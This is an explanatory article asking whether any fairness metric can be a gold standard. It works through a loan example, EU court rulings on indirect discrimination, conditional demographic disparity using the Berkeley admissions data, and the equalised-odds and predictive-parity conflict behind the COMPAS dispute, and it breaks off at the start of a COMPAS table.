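# Is There a Gold-Standard Metric for Algorithmic Fairness?

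## What a fairness metric is and what a gold standard would have to do

Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use software to estimate things about people, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, whether a patient is ill, or whether a defendant will commit another crime. This software can produce worse outcomes for one sex or ethnic group even if nobody intended it. This can happen even if the software has no data on sex or ethnicity, because other data, such as postcodes, can stand in for them. A fairness metric is a formula that checks for this by comparing a system's predictions, decisions or errors across groups or individuals and producing a number. The groups of most interest are protected groups, meaning people who share a trait, such as sex or ethnicity, on the basis of which the law forbids discrimination.

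There are dozens of fairness metrics, and they often give conflicting results for the same system. Researchers argued over them in the 1960s and 1970s, around the time of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, and then largely dropped the subject. The debate resumed in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, wrongly rated Black defendants as higher-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The tool's maker defended it with a different metric. Legislation has not settled which metric to use. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, but does not specify how to measure it. Courts, auditors and researchers have therefore looked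 for a gold standard, one metric with authority over the others.

### Scores, thresholds and decisions

For example, a lender's software might read an applicant's records and produce a score, here a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance that the applicant will repay. The lender picks a threshold, say 0.5, and decides to lend only to applicants who score above it. It's useful to distinguish scores from decisions because some fairness metrics assess the scores and others assess only the decisions.

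The target variable is the recorded outcome that the software predicts. Here it is repayment; in crime prediction it is usually rearrest, which is different from committing a crime. A group's base rate is the share of its members who actually have the outcome.

Suppose 200 people apply, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. Every applicant scores either 0.8 or 0.2, and only those who score 0.8 get a loan.

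| Group and decision | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, score 0.8, loan | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| A, score 0.2, no loan | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| B, score 0.8, loan | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| B, score 0.2, no loan | 15 | 60 | 75 |

The base rate is 50% in group A (50 out of 100 people would repay) and 35% in group B. A real lender could not fill in this table, because it never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

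Each group has four cells, and almost every metric for yes-or-no decisions is calculated from the counts in them. People who get a loan and would repay it are true positives, and those who get a loan and would default are false positives. Among people who don't get a loan, those who would repay are false negatives and those who would default are true negatives. Dividing the count in one cell, or a sum of counts, by another count or sum gives the basic rates.

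| Rate | What it divides | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Loans by all applicants | 50/100 = 50% | 25/100 = 25% |
| True positive rate | Repayers with a loan by all repayers | 40/50 = 80% | 20/35 = 57% |
| False negative rate | Repayers without a loan by all repayers | 10/50 = 20% | 15/35 = 43% |
| False positive rate | Defaulters with a loan by all defaulters | 10/50 = 20% | 5/65 = 7.7% |
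| Precision | Repayers with a loan by all loans | 40/50 = 80% | 20/25 = 80% |
| Negative predictive value | Defaulters without a loan by all refusals | 40/50 = 80% | 60/75 = 80% |
| Accuracy | Correct predictions by all applicants | 80/100 = 80% | 80/100 = 80% |

So the same lender passes some tests and fails others. It fails demographic parity, which requires selecting each group at the same rate, and equalised odds, which requires the same false positive and false negative rates in each group. It passes predictive parity, which requires positive predictions to be correct equally often in each group. It also passes calibration within groups, because in each group 80% of the people who score 0.8 would repay, as would 20% of those who score 0.2.

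A creditworthy member of group B has a 57% chance of getting a loan, compared with 80% for a creditworthy member of group A, and so has good reason to complain. The lender can answer that loans to the two groups are equally safe and that it applies the same threshold to both. All of this is true, and no further data about the 200 applicants would settle who is right.

The results also depend on the threshold. Suppose the lender lowers it to 0.1 and keeps the same software. Everyone now gets a loan, so the selection, true positive and false positive rates are all 100% in both groups, and the lender passes the two tests it failed before. But precision drops to the base rate, which is 50% in group A and 35% in group B, so predictive parity no longer holds. The scores are still calibrated because they haven't changed.

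### Which outcome counts as positive

The moral weight of a positive prediction depends on the field. In the loan example, it is good news for the applicant. In crime prediction, it is usually bad news for the defendant, because it means the software expects them to reoffend. A false positive is then a defendant who may sit in jail for a crime they were never going to commit.

Software makes this worse. AIF360, IBM's free toolkit for measuring bias, defines "positive" as the label favourable to the person. For the COMPAS data, the default favourable label is "No recid.", meaning no new offence. A false positive is then someone who was predicted not to reoffend but did, which is the reverse of the usual meaning in recidivism prediction. The error that ProPublica complained about becomes a false negative.

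The same thing would happen to the lender if its software predicted default instead of repayment. Every applicant would get the same decision, but the false positive rates would change from 20% and 7.7% to 20% and 43%, so the other group would now have the higher rate. Anyone comparing false positive rates from two audits first has to find out which outcome each auditor called positive.

### Four things a gold standard could be

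People who want a gold standard may want a metric to fill any of four roles, and an argument that it fails in one role may not show that it fails in another.

A metric could be a necessary condition for fairness, meaning that every fair system must meet it. A single fair system that violates the metric would refute this. Grazioso and colleagues give a counterexample to equal selection rates. Clinicians do not want software to diagnose an illness equally often in men and women, because the illness may be more common in one sex. If a diagnostic tool with unequal rates can be fair, equal rates are not necessary for fairness in general. They could still be necessary in a narrower domain such as hiring, but then they would not be a standard for every system. The impossibility theorems show that certain metrics cannot all hold when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. Two metrics that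 no system can satisfy together cannot both be necessary, unless no system can be fair when those conditions hold.

A metric could instead be a sufficient condition, one that guarantees fairness. A counterexample would then be an unfair system that satisfies the metric, and it is easy to construct one for equal accuracy. A lender could assess 100 applicants in each of two groups and make 20 mistakes in each. In group A, every creditworthy applicant gets a loan, and all 20 mistakes are loans to people who will default. In group B, the lender refuses 20 of the 35 applicants who would have repaid and makes no other mistakes. Accuracy is 80% in both groups, but hardly anyone would call the lender fair.

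A more general worry about sufficiency is that a metric measures a system's outputs and may miss problems in what went into it. In Communications of the ACM's *Finding the Fairness in AI*, Rumi Chunara of New York University describes models for predicting patients' risk of death that did not transfer well between hospitals or regions and whose performance differed by race. Chunara's group suspects that the training data is the cause. Equalizing the models' performance across races would not explain why it differed, and Chunara warns against relying on metrics alone.

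The third role is default evidence, meaning the metric that a court or an auditor computes first and acts on unless somebody gives a good reason not to. The "gold standard" associated with the European Court of Justice has this role. Grazioso and colleagues stress that a statistical disparity does not necessarily amount to discrimination. But under the EU's directive on racial equality, it may allow a court to presume discrimination, and the organisation then has to prove that it treated people equally. One misleading result does not disqualify a metric from this role, because the organisation has a chance to explain the result. A critic would have to show that the metric often misleads, or that another would do better on the data courts can obtain. Comparing selection rates may therefore provide reasonable evidence even if equal rates are not a necessary condition for fairness, as the diagnosis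 case suggests.

Evidence also needs a cut-off, because metrics produce a sliding scale and a court has to decide one way or the other. Nikola Konstantinov, a researcher at ETH Zürich, told Communications of the ACM that the yes-or-no question is "essentially juridical". Toolkits set cut-offs anyway. *Fair Enough* (Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) reports that AIF360 treats a difference between groups as fair if it lies between -0.1 and 0.1, and a ratio as fair if it lies between 0.8 and 1.2. These two rules can contradict each other. If a lender approves 2% of group A and 1% of group B, the difference is 0.01, which passes, but the ratio is 0.5, which fails. The result of the ratio rule can also depend on which group is the numerator. A ratio of 0.82 passes, but swapping the groups turns it into 1.22, which fails. An upper limit of 1.25, which is 1 divided by 0.8, would avoid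 this.

Finally, a metric could be a ranking score, a single number that orders systems from less fair to more fair. This is the most demanding role in one respect, because the number has to get every comparison right, even between two flawed systems. One pair in the wrong order refutes it. AWS's *Post-training Data and Model Bias Metrics*, the documentation for a bias-checking service called Clarify from Amazon's cloud business, uses the generalised entropy index to tell which of two loan models spreads good outcomes more unevenly. As AIF360 computes the index, each person receives a benefit of 1 for a correct prediction, 2 for a false positive and 0 for a false negative, and the index measures how unequal these benefits are. A model whose predictions are all correct gets the best value, zero, but so does a model whose predictions are all false positives, since everyone then has the same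 benefit of 2. A lender whose hundred borrowers all default therefore ties with a lender that never makes a mistake. The case is extreme, and the index might still order ordinary models sensibly, but it fails as a ranking of all systems.

### How many metrics are in circulation

Most people who measure fairness use ready-made code. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) covers 13 libraries. The total number of metrics in them depends on what one counts.

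LF AI, the Linux Foundation project that has hosted AIF360 since 2020, advertises "over seventy metrics". AIF360's main class for measuring a classifier has 72 entries, but 13 are counts, such as the number of people in the data or the number of false negatives, and seven are second names for other entries. Only 33 entries compare groups or measure inequality between people, or 31 without the second names. Majumder and colleagues put the toolkit's total at 45 in 2021.

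Other toolkits list fewer metrics. Fairlearn's *API Docs* list six ready-made comparisons: demographic parity, equalised odds and equal opportunity (the same true positive rate in each group), each as a difference and as a ratio. Fairlearn can also split any other performance measure by group, so the number of possible comparisons has no upper limit. Aequitas, a toolkit for auditors and policymakers as well as programmers, computes 14 quantities for each group and builds its fairness metrics as ratios between groups. AWS says Clarify has eleven metrics for trained models but lists 13, plus eight for the data before a model is trained. AWS closed Clarify to new customers on 30 June 2026, according to a notice in AWS's *Conditional Demographic Disparity in Predicted Labels (CDDPL)*.

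FairBench, a library that aims to compute as many combinations as possible, produces the most numbers. An example in its *Reports* concerns five people, two men and three women, each with one yes-or-no prediction. The default report on them contains 115 numbers.

There are so many metrics partly because people disagree about what to compare. AWS's *Pre-training Bias Metrics* shows this with lending. One might compare the number of loans each group receives. But the groups may not have applied in equal numbers, so one might divide by applicants, or by qualified applicants if those numbers differ too. Each of these seemingly small technical corrections changes what a group is entitled to expect. In the loan example, the three versions give 50 loans for group A against 25 for group B, then 50% against 25%, then 80% against 57%. The first two gaps match only because 100 people applied from each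 group. If 50 people had applied from group B, its 25 loans would have meant a 50% rate, the same as group A's.

*Towards Standardizing AI Bias Exploration* (Krasanakis and Papadopoulos, 2024) breaks metrics down into four choices: which groups to compare, what to measure in each group, how to compare two groups, and how to combine many comparisons into one number. Any new combination of these choices is a new metric. FairBench, which grew out of this work, applies up to 11 ways of summarising to 12 basic measures, which produces the 115 numbers.

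Even a choice as routine as whether to subtract or divide two rates can change a conclusion. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the lender's gap between groups A and B is worse among people who would repay or among people who would default. The gap is worse among repayers if the auditor subtracts the rates, at 23 percentage points (80% against 57%) compared with 12 among defaulters (20% against 7.7%). It is worse among defaulters if the auditor divides them, because group B's rate is 0.38 of group A's among defaulters and 0.71 among repayers.

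Majumder and colleagues studied how much fairness metrics duplicate one another. They trained models on seven public datasets, with and without two methods for reducing bias, computed 26 metrics for classifiers, and grouped those that rose and fell together into seven clusters. They recommend choosing the kind of fairness one wants and testing one metric from each relevant cluster. The exact number of clusters deserves little weight, because seven datasets are not many and metrics that move together on these may diverge on others. The more important finding for a gold standard is that the metrics often gave markedly conflicting results about whether a model was biased, and some still did after the bias-reduction methods were applied, so removing duplicate metrics does not resolve the conflict.

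*A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025), a survey of 95 studies, lists equalised odds, equal opportunity and demographic parity as the most widely recognised definitions. The lender in the loan example fails all three, even though its scores mean exactly the same thing in both groups.

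## Equal selection rates and the European court's "gold standard"

Demographic parity, or equal selection rates, is also known as statistical parity or independence. Writing Ŷ = 1 for a decision to select someone, the requirement for groups A and B is

P(Ŷ = 1 | group A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | group B).

The lender in the loan example misses parity by 25 percentage points. The main objection to the parity formula is that it ignores whether applicants repay. This also makes it easy to use, since an auditor needs only the decisions and each applicant's group, and doesn't have to guess whether people who were denied loans would have repaid them.

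### Perfect predictions and unequal rates

If the lender bought software that predicted repayment perfectly, it would lend only to the 50 people in group A and the 35 in group B who would repay. Its selection rates would be 50% and 35%, so it would still fail demographic parity, as any perfect predictor does when base rates differ. To pass, it would have to turn away 15 creditworthy people in group A, lend to 15 people in group B who would default, or do some of both. Lending to those 15 might not help them, because a default can ruin a borrower's credit record.

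Equal rates don't guarantee fairness either. Suppose each group has 100 applicants. A lender could approve the 50 safest from group A and choose 50 from group B at random. Both selection rates would be 50%, but about two-thirds of the loans to group B would go to people who will default, and about half of its creditworthy members would be turned down.

Defenders of parity can reply that the software is perfect only at predicting a recorded outcome, which may already reflect unfair treatment. In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021) use hiring to distinguish two ways this happens. People develop their innate potential into abilities, which an employer cannot observe directly and must judge from CVs and interviews. Measurement bias occurs when CVs understate what one group can do. "Life's bias" occurs earlier, for example when one group went to worse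 schools and its CVs accurately reflect the result. Equal selection rates could compensate for either. In the loan example, group B's lower base rate might exist because employers pay its members less for the same work, and a perfect predictor would then lead to fewer loans for them because of that unequal pay.

This suggests a rule that equal rates should be required if and only if the differences between groups come from injustice or faulty measurement. Hertweck and colleagues argue, with two counterexamples, that the rule does not always hold. Suppose poverty has unjustly left one group in worse health. A hospital that treated the same share of both groups would leave more of the sicker group without the care they need. So even when a difference is unjust, whether to require equal rates also depends on what the decision is for.

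Demographic parity is therefore better suited to the role of default evidence, which is closer to how EU law uses it.

### What the European court said

EU law distinguishes direct discrimination, in which a rule refers to a protected trait, from indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts people with that trait at a particular disadvantage. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) expect most cases about algorithms to involve indirect discrimination, where a claimant usually has to compare groups. They brought the phrase "gold standard" into the debate about fairness metrics as their label for a method of comparison that the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, described in *Seymour-Smith* (1999).

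The case concerned a British rule that employees could complain of unfair dismissal only after two years in the job. The "best approach", in the court's words, was to work out the proportions of men in the workforce who can and cannot meet the requirement, do the same for women, and compare the results. Counting the people affected isn't enough, because the count also depends on how many men and women have jobs. In the vocabulary of fairness metrics, this is a comparison of selection rates.

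In this case, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the requirement. The court considered this difference too small to show indirect discrimination, although it said that a smaller gap could count if it persisted over a long period. The difference looks larger when one compares the rates of failing to qualify. Women qualified at 0.89 times the rate of men, which would also pass the US four-fifths rule. But 31.1% of women failed to qualify, compared with 22.6% of men, so women were 38% more likely to be excluded. The "best approach" specifies what to compare, but not how large a gap must be to show indirect discrimination.

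Wachter and colleagues object that even in this case the court explicitly examined only the people who qualified. The objection seems a little harsh because, as they acknowledge, with two sexes the shares who failed to qualify can be calculated by subtraction. Cases about part-time work provide better evidence of inconsistency.

In *Gerster* (1997), a Bavarian rule gave some part-time civil servants credit for only two-thirds of their years of service when they sought promotion. The court relied on the fact that 87% of the part-timers were women and did not examine the full-timers, although it had statistics on them. In *Bilka* (1986), a German department store refused a pension to a woman who had worked there part-time for 15 years. According to *Gender equality at work*, published by the Court of Justice of the European Union, the court ruled that excluding part-timers could be indirect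 discrimination if it affected "a far greater number of women than men". The store had pointed out that women made up 72% of its staff but received 81.3% of its pensions. The court did not pursue this point. If those figures describe comparable people, women were over-represented among those who benefited, and a full comparison would have favoured the store. The two groups may not be comparable, though, because pensioners belong to an earlier workforce.

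The court made both rulings before it announced its method in *Seymour-Smith*, but it continued the same practice afterwards. In *Schönheit* (2003), it found a presumption of discrimination because 87.9% of the part-timers were women, and in *Moreno* (2012) it treated 80% as enough.

More recent judgments follow the method more closely. In a case about Spanish domestic workers, more than 95% of whom were women, the Court of Justice of the European Union compared the proportions of all female and all male employees whom the rule affected. In *Alcampo and Others* (2025), the court went further and rejected a claim because it lacked such a comparison. A Spanish cashier had reduced her hours to care for a child and then suffered an accident at work, and the authorities based her incapacity pension on her reduced salary. Of the 224,513 workers who had cut their hours for childcare, 90% were women.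 The court replied that the pension rule had not disadvantaged most of these workers, since it affected only those whom an accident had left unable to work, and that it could not tell from the figures what proportions of male and female workers the rule disadvantaged.

A fuller comparison is a better measurement than the one in *Gerster*, where 87% was enough, but it requires data that claimants often lack. The court has held that employers need not hand over other employees' personal data to help someone sue them, although refusing to provide information can count against an employer. The imbalance may be worse with automated systems, since Wachter and colleagues expect that, without regulation, only the organisations running those systems will have the data and expertise to produce the statistics.

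### Contextual equality

Wachter and colleagues call the courts' case-by-case method "contextual equality". Judges decide whom a rule affects, who counts as comparable, how serious the harm is and what evidence to accept. They use phrases such as "considerably more" and "far more" rather than fixed thresholds. One of the court's advisers suggested in *Nolte* (1995) that a 60% female disadvantaged group would probably not be enough to show discrimination.

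These decisions can determine which statistics are relevant, or whether any are needed. In *Voß*, the court rejected statistics on part-time work in Berlin because the rule applied throughout Germany. In *Jyske Finans*, a man challenged extra identity checks on car loan applicants born outside the EU. The court refused to treat country of birth as a stand-in for ethnic origin, so a gap between applicants born in different countries would not by itself have proved his case. In *Schnorbus*, the court did not need statistics to find that a preference for people who had done compulsory military service disadvantaged women, because only men had to serve.

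The threshold can also be lower for minorities. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, found discrimination in a Czech case about special schools where Roma children made up between 50% and 90% of some classes. The contrast with their share of the population, about 2%, mattered more than whether they were a majority in a class.

A developer therefore cannot look up the legal definition of a fair gap and write it into software. Wachter and colleagues regard this flexibility as a strength of the law, but worry that it lets companies choose whichever metric makes them look best. The researchers want courts to receive the same kind of statistics in each case but remain free to interpret them differently.

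### Why a majority test fails minorities

To find such a statistic, Wachter and colleagues compare two tests that they see in the court's rulings. Both look at who makes up the winners and losers:

A = protected people who get the benefit ÷ all people who get it

D = protected people who miss out ÷ all people who miss out

Demographic disparity exists if D > A. Negative dominance exists if D > 50% > A, meaning that the protected group is a majority of those who miss out and a minority of those who benefit. If group B is the protected group in the loan example, A is 25/75, or 33%, and D is 75/125, or 60%, so the lender's decisions show both.

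D is greater than A exactly when the protected group has a lower selection rate than everyone else. If a group makes up a larger share of the losers than of the winners, it must have more losers per winner than everyone else. The two tests agree when the protected group is exactly half the population. The group's share of the population is an average of A and D, weighted by the numbers of winners and losers, so if that share is 50% and D is above 50%, A must be below 50%. Many early EU cases were about women, who are roughly half the population, so the choice of test often made little difference.

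It makes a large difference for minorities. Wachter and colleagues imagine one company with 55 women and 55 men, and another with 100 white and 10 black employees. The first makes a decision that harms every woman, and the second makes one that harms every black employee. The question is how many men or white employees each decision would also have to harm before a test no longer flagged it.

| | 55 women, 55 men | 10 black, 100 white employees |
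|---|---|---|
| Under D > A | All 55 men | All 100 white employees |
| Under D > 50% > A | All 55 men | 10 white employees |

Negative dominance gives smaller groups less protection. The mostly white company can harm all of its black employees and only a tenth of its white ones and still pass the test, because black employees are then exactly half of those harmed, not a majority.

A ban on beards at work is a more realistic example. About 37% of British men have facial hair, while practising Sikhs are 0.8% of the population of England and Wales. If all Sikh men wear beards, the ban excludes every one of them, but they make up only about 2% of the men it excludes. Negative dominance would not detect this, but D > A would, since no Sikh men are among those the ban leaves unaffected.

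The majority test also allows a defence that Wachter and colleagues call "divide and conquer". A company that has disadvantaged women could divide them into black women, white women, Asian women and so on, and show that none of these groups makes up a majority of the people affected. Under D > A, the same division gives the company more comparisons to answer for. It is less clear whether a court would accept those comparisons. In *Parris*, the European Court of Justice refused to recognise discrimination based on age and sexual orientation combined if neither alone had led to discrimination.

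The court has since rejected the requirement that men form a majority of those who benefit. Two part-time carers sued KfH, a German dialysis provider that paid overtime bonuses only for hours beyond a full-time schedule. According to the employment law firm Kliemt (2024), women were 77% of the staff, 85% of part-timers (D) and 68% of full-timers (A). Germany's Federal Labour Court asked whether it also mattered that most full-timers were women. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *KfH Kuratorium für Dialyse und Nierentransplantation* (2024), answered that it was enough if the rule disadvantaged a significantly higher proportion of women than of men. Kliemt's percentages imply that about 58% of the women and 35% of the men worked part-time. Littler's *Overtime Pay for Part-Time Workers* reports that in December 2024 the German court found indirect discrimination against women.

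The condition D > A avoids the majority problem, but the size of D − A still depends on the size of the protected group. Suppose each of the two companies harms its whole protected group and 60% of everyone else. In the company with equal numbers of men and women, 55 of the 88 people harmed are women, so D is 62.5%. In the mostly white company, 10 of the 70 people harmed are black, so D is 14.3%. A is zero in both. The rates of harm are identical, but D − A is more than four times as large in the first company. A judge who used D − A to decide how serious a disparity was could still underestimate harm to a small minority, and would do better to look at the selection rates too.

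### Conditional demographic disparity and the Berkeley admissions

An overall gap may have an explanation that a court would accept. Wachter and colleagues therefore propose measuring the gap among people who share some relevant attribute, such as their grades or the department to which they applied. This is conditional demographic disparity, which they adapted from a 2013 paper by Faisal Kamiran, Indrė Žliobaitė and Toon Calders. For people with attribute R, one calculates the two shares as before and checks whether

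D_R > A_R.

If a university admits 70% of white applicants with perfect grades, conditional parity requires it to admit 70% of black applicants with perfect grades.

Their main example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and J. W. O'Connell analysed in 1975. The university admitted 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants, a difference far too large to be due to chance. But when the three researchers looked for the departments responsible, they found none with a significant bias against women.

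Wachter and colleagues use published figures for six of the departments. The table below recalculates the shares from their counts.

| Department | Applicants | Women among the admitted (A) | Women among the rejected (D) | D − A, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 933 | 89 of 601 = 14.8% | 19 of 332 = 5.7% | −9.1 |
| B | 545 | 17 of 330 = 5.2% | 8 of 215 = 3.7% | −1.4 |
| C | 918 | 202 of 322 = 62.7% | 391 of 596 = 65.6% | +2.9 |
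| D | 792 | 131 of 269 = 48.7% | 244 of 523 = 46.7% | −2.0 |
| E | 584 | 94 of 147 = 63.9% | 299 of 437 = 68.4% | +4.5 |
| F | 714 | 24 of 46 = 52.2% | 317 of 668 = 47.5% | −4.7 |
| All six | 4,486 | 557 of 1,715 = 32.5% | 1,278 of 2,771 = 46.1% | +13.6 |

(The copy of these data that comes with the statistics software R has 353 men admitted to department B, not the 313 in their table. Using 353 hardly changes the results.)

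Across all six departments, women are 32.5% of those admitted and 46.1% of those rejected, which is a clear demographic disparity. Negative dominance would not detect it, because 46.1% is less than half. The pattern mostly disappears within departments, with women doing better than men in four and worse in two.

This happened because men and women tended to apply to different departments. Departments A and B admitted more than 60% of their applicants, and about half of the men but only 7% of the women applied there. The other four departments admitted between 6% and 35%. Most women therefore applied to departments that were harder for both men and women to get into. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

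To get one number, one can average the departmental gaps, giving each department a weight equal to its number of applicants:

Size-weighted gap = (1/N) × Σ nᵢ(Dᵢ − Aᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of applicants to department i, and N is the total of 4,486. The result is about −0.02, compared with +0.14 if we ignore departments. The minus sign means that women make up a slightly smaller share of the rejected than of the admitted, so the remaining gap slightly favours them. Averaging admission rates in the same way gives about 43% for women and 38% for men, which makes the same gap look larger.

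### Evidence for a judge

Wachter and colleagues propose the measure as baseline evidence that both sides would have and a judge would interpret. They do not claim that −0.02 proves Berkeley did not discriminate, or that +0.14 would have proved it did. A company could also use the measure as an early warning while developing a system.

One reason for this restraint is that the number leaves out most of what a court has to decide. A judge still has to settle who belongs in the comparison, how serious the harm is, how much disparity is too much and whether the organisation has a good justification. Wachter and colleagues argue that only courts and regulators have the democratic legitimacy to answer these questions. A developer who writes a threshold into code effectively answers them without that legitimacy.

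They also prefer describing the size of the gap to testing its statistical significance. A system that makes decisions about millions of people can show a highly significant difference too small to matter in anyone's life. The size of the gap is more informative for a judge and easier to understand without much statistical training.

For this purpose, the measure clearly improves on the majority test. How well it does otherwise depends largely on the attribute R.

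### Who chooses the attribute

Conditioning on department treats the choice of department as an acceptable explanation. That may be reasonable when judging an admissions officer, who has to choose among the people who apply, but it is less reasonable when judging the university as a whole. If Berkeley had given fewer places to certain subjects because women favoured them, the departmental figures could look the same. They also don't show why so few women applied to departments A and B.

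Conditioning on the attribute can even hide the discrimination completely. In *KfH*, the employer's rule disadvantaged part-timers, most of whom were women. The difference between the sexes disappears after conditioning on working hours, because the rule treats male and female part-timers alike, and male and female full-timers alike. The same would happen in *Gerster* and *Bilka*. An attribute cannot be an innocent explanation for the harm if it defines whom the rule harms.

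Similarly, a bank might condition on postcode in a city where past housing discrimination still determines who lives where. Much of the gap between ethnic groups could then disappear from the statistic even though the same people get loans.

Wachter and colleagues answer that courts, not developers, should decide which attributes are reasonable. This is sensible once a case reaches court, but most systems never get that far, and someone has to choose an attribute for a routine audit. A company will prefer attributes that explain its gap away and a claimant will prefer to use none, so the measure does not end the "battle of numbers" that one of the court's advisers feared. Still, two experts who report different gaps can trace the difference to the attributes they chose, and a judge can decide between them.

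Read strictly, the formal definition requires that D_R not exceed A_R for any choice of attributes, including none. Berkeley would fail on its overall gap alone, and departments C and E would fail too. The proposal relies on a practical version, in which an acceptable attribute can explain a gap, so somebody has to judge which attributes are acceptable in R. The same three researchers later classified metrics by whether they preserve existing inequalities, which bears directly on that judgement.

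### Small groups and averages

Each added attribute also leaves fewer people in each comparison. Only 25 women applied to department B, which rejected eight of them. If it had rejected two more, women would have made up a slightly larger share of the rejected than of the admitted, reversing the gap. With enough attributes, each group would contain only one person, so no comparison would be possible.

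Searching through many small groups creates false alarms too. If a test wrongly flags 5% of departments that treat everyone equally, an auditor who tests 20 such departments has a 64% chance of flagging at least one. Wachter and colleagues recommend testing a group separately if there was already good reason to suspect bias there, and otherwise averaging across the groups.

But an average can hide real differences. They attribute the swings between Berkeley's departments to chance, which is hard to accept for department A, where 82% of the 108 female applicants and 62% of the 825 male applicants were admitted. If men and women had the same chance of admission, a difference that large would occur less than one time in ten thousand. Department A also accounts for nearly all of the −0.02. Without it, the size-weighted gap is −0.001, because the gaps in the remaining departments almost cancel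 out. A university could get the same reassuring result by favouring men in one department and women in another, so a court should see the departmental table as well as the average.

### Adoption and later criticism

Amazon's bias-checking service, Clarify, includes conditional demographic disparity for training data and for a model's predictions, and uses the size-weighted average. The customer chooses the attribute, so in practice the developer or auditor makes the decision that Wachter and colleagues wanted to leave to courts. Fairlearn's ready-made comparisons don't include the measure.

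In *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers under fairness constraints and used conditional demographic disparity to examine whether it is possible to reduce bias and still leave room for a judge's contextual assessment. They describe their results as preliminary and call for more case studies.

Changing a model to close the gap is riskier than measuring the gap. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) warns that where groups really do differ, as age groups may in financial services, forcing equal rates even among otherwise similar people could harm the protected group and probably be unlawful. It proposes conditional estimation parity instead, which concerns disparities in a model's estimates and allows for true differences between groups. Where there are no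 true differences, this is equivalent to conditional demographic parity. The proposal avoids the perfect-predictor objection but loses the main practical advantage of selection rates, because it requires knowing the true differences. The warning matters less for a court that only uses the gap as evidence, since the organisation can show that the difference is real.

*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) is more sceptical of turning the law into metrics. It argues that EU law does not give programmers explicit rules to encode, and that demographic parity rests on the moral assumption that whether people deserve a benefit does not depend on their recorded outcome. The law is also limited in scope. An auditor could precisely measure how much more often a lender rejects poor applicants than rich ones, but the EU's equality directives do not protect people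 on the basis of income.

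## Equal error rates, predictive parity and the proof that they conflict

Unlike demographic parity, metrics that compare errors account for actual outcomes, and a perfect predictor passes them even when base rates differ. But an auditor needs recorded outcomes, and a lender has none for the applicants it rejected.

There are two main ways to compare errors. Equalised odds takes people with the same outcome, such as everyone who would repay a loan, and compares how the software treated them. Predictive parity takes people whom the software treated the same, such as everyone who got a loan, and compares their outcomes. Software that predicts imperfectly can rarely satisfy both, even though they sound similar.

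### Equalised odds and equal opportunity

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, defined equalised odds and a weaker version, equal opportunity. If Y = 1 means that an applicant would repay and Ŷ = 1 means that they get a loan, equalised odds requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, group A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, group B), for both y = 1 and y = 0.

The condition for y = 1 makes the true positive rates equal, and the condition for y = 0 makes the false positive rates equal. Equal opportunity requires only the condition for y = 1.

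Equal opportunity gives a creditworthy applicant the same chance of a loan in either group. It guarantees nothing to people who would default, which may be acceptable in lending. Hardt and colleagues use y = 1 for the outcome that counts in a person's favour, so in a criminal court equal opportunity would compare defendants who will not reoffend across groups. Equalised odds also protects people with the unfavourable outcome from being treated worse than their counterparts in the other group.

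Equal error rates are harder for the decision maker to achieve. In the loan example, the true positive rate is 80% in group A and 57% in group B, and the false positive rates are 20% and 7.7%. The lender can equalise both rates across the groups using only its existing scores, but it has to decide some applications at random. The most accurate way is to refuse about 12 of the 50 high-scoring applicants in group A and lend to about 6 of the 75 low-scoring applicants in group B. About 61% of the repayers and 15% of the defaulters in each group would then get loans, and accuracy would fall from 80% to about 75%.

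The 12 people refused in group A are just as likely to repay as the 38 who get loans, so they have an obvious complaint. Hardt and colleagues defend the requirement by arguing that it shifts the burden of uncertainty from the protected group to the decision maker. Before the change, creditworthy members of group B lost loans because the lender had poor information about them. Afterwards the lender loses business too, and can win it back by collecting better data on group B. This is a good argument about incentives, but it doesn't do much for the 12 applicants, who also lose out and can't improve the lender's data.

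### Predictive parity

Predictive parity requires equal precision, also called positive predictive value or PPV:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, group A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, group B).

Predictive parity is mainly useful to the person making the decision. A lender knows that its loans to the two groups are equally safe, and a judge can read "high risk" the same way for Black and white defendants. Someone who receives a positive prediction also has a guarantee that it is no more likely to be wrong in their group than in the other.

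Equal precision guarantees nothing to people who receive a negative prediction. If the lender lent to only five people in group B and four of them repaid, precision would still be 80% in both groups, but the lender would have refused 31 of the 35 creditworthy people in group B. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, a survey of this debate, cites Arvind Narayanan's point that different metrics reflect the perspectives of different people. A decision maker who wants accurate information may care most about calibration, while a defendant worries about being falsely labeled "high risk".

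Calibration within groups is the closest equivalent of predictive parity for scores, but one can hold without the other, as happened when the lender lowered its threshold to 0.1.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS gives defendants a score from 1 to 10, based on their answers to a survey, and judges have used it when deciding whether to release people before trial. In 2016, ProPublica obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked whether they were arrested again within two years. ProPublica counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction that someone would reoffend.

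Chouldechova (2017) analysed the same records in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. The table shows Chouldechova's base rates next to ProPublica's error rates, and the last row gives the precision calculated from both.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
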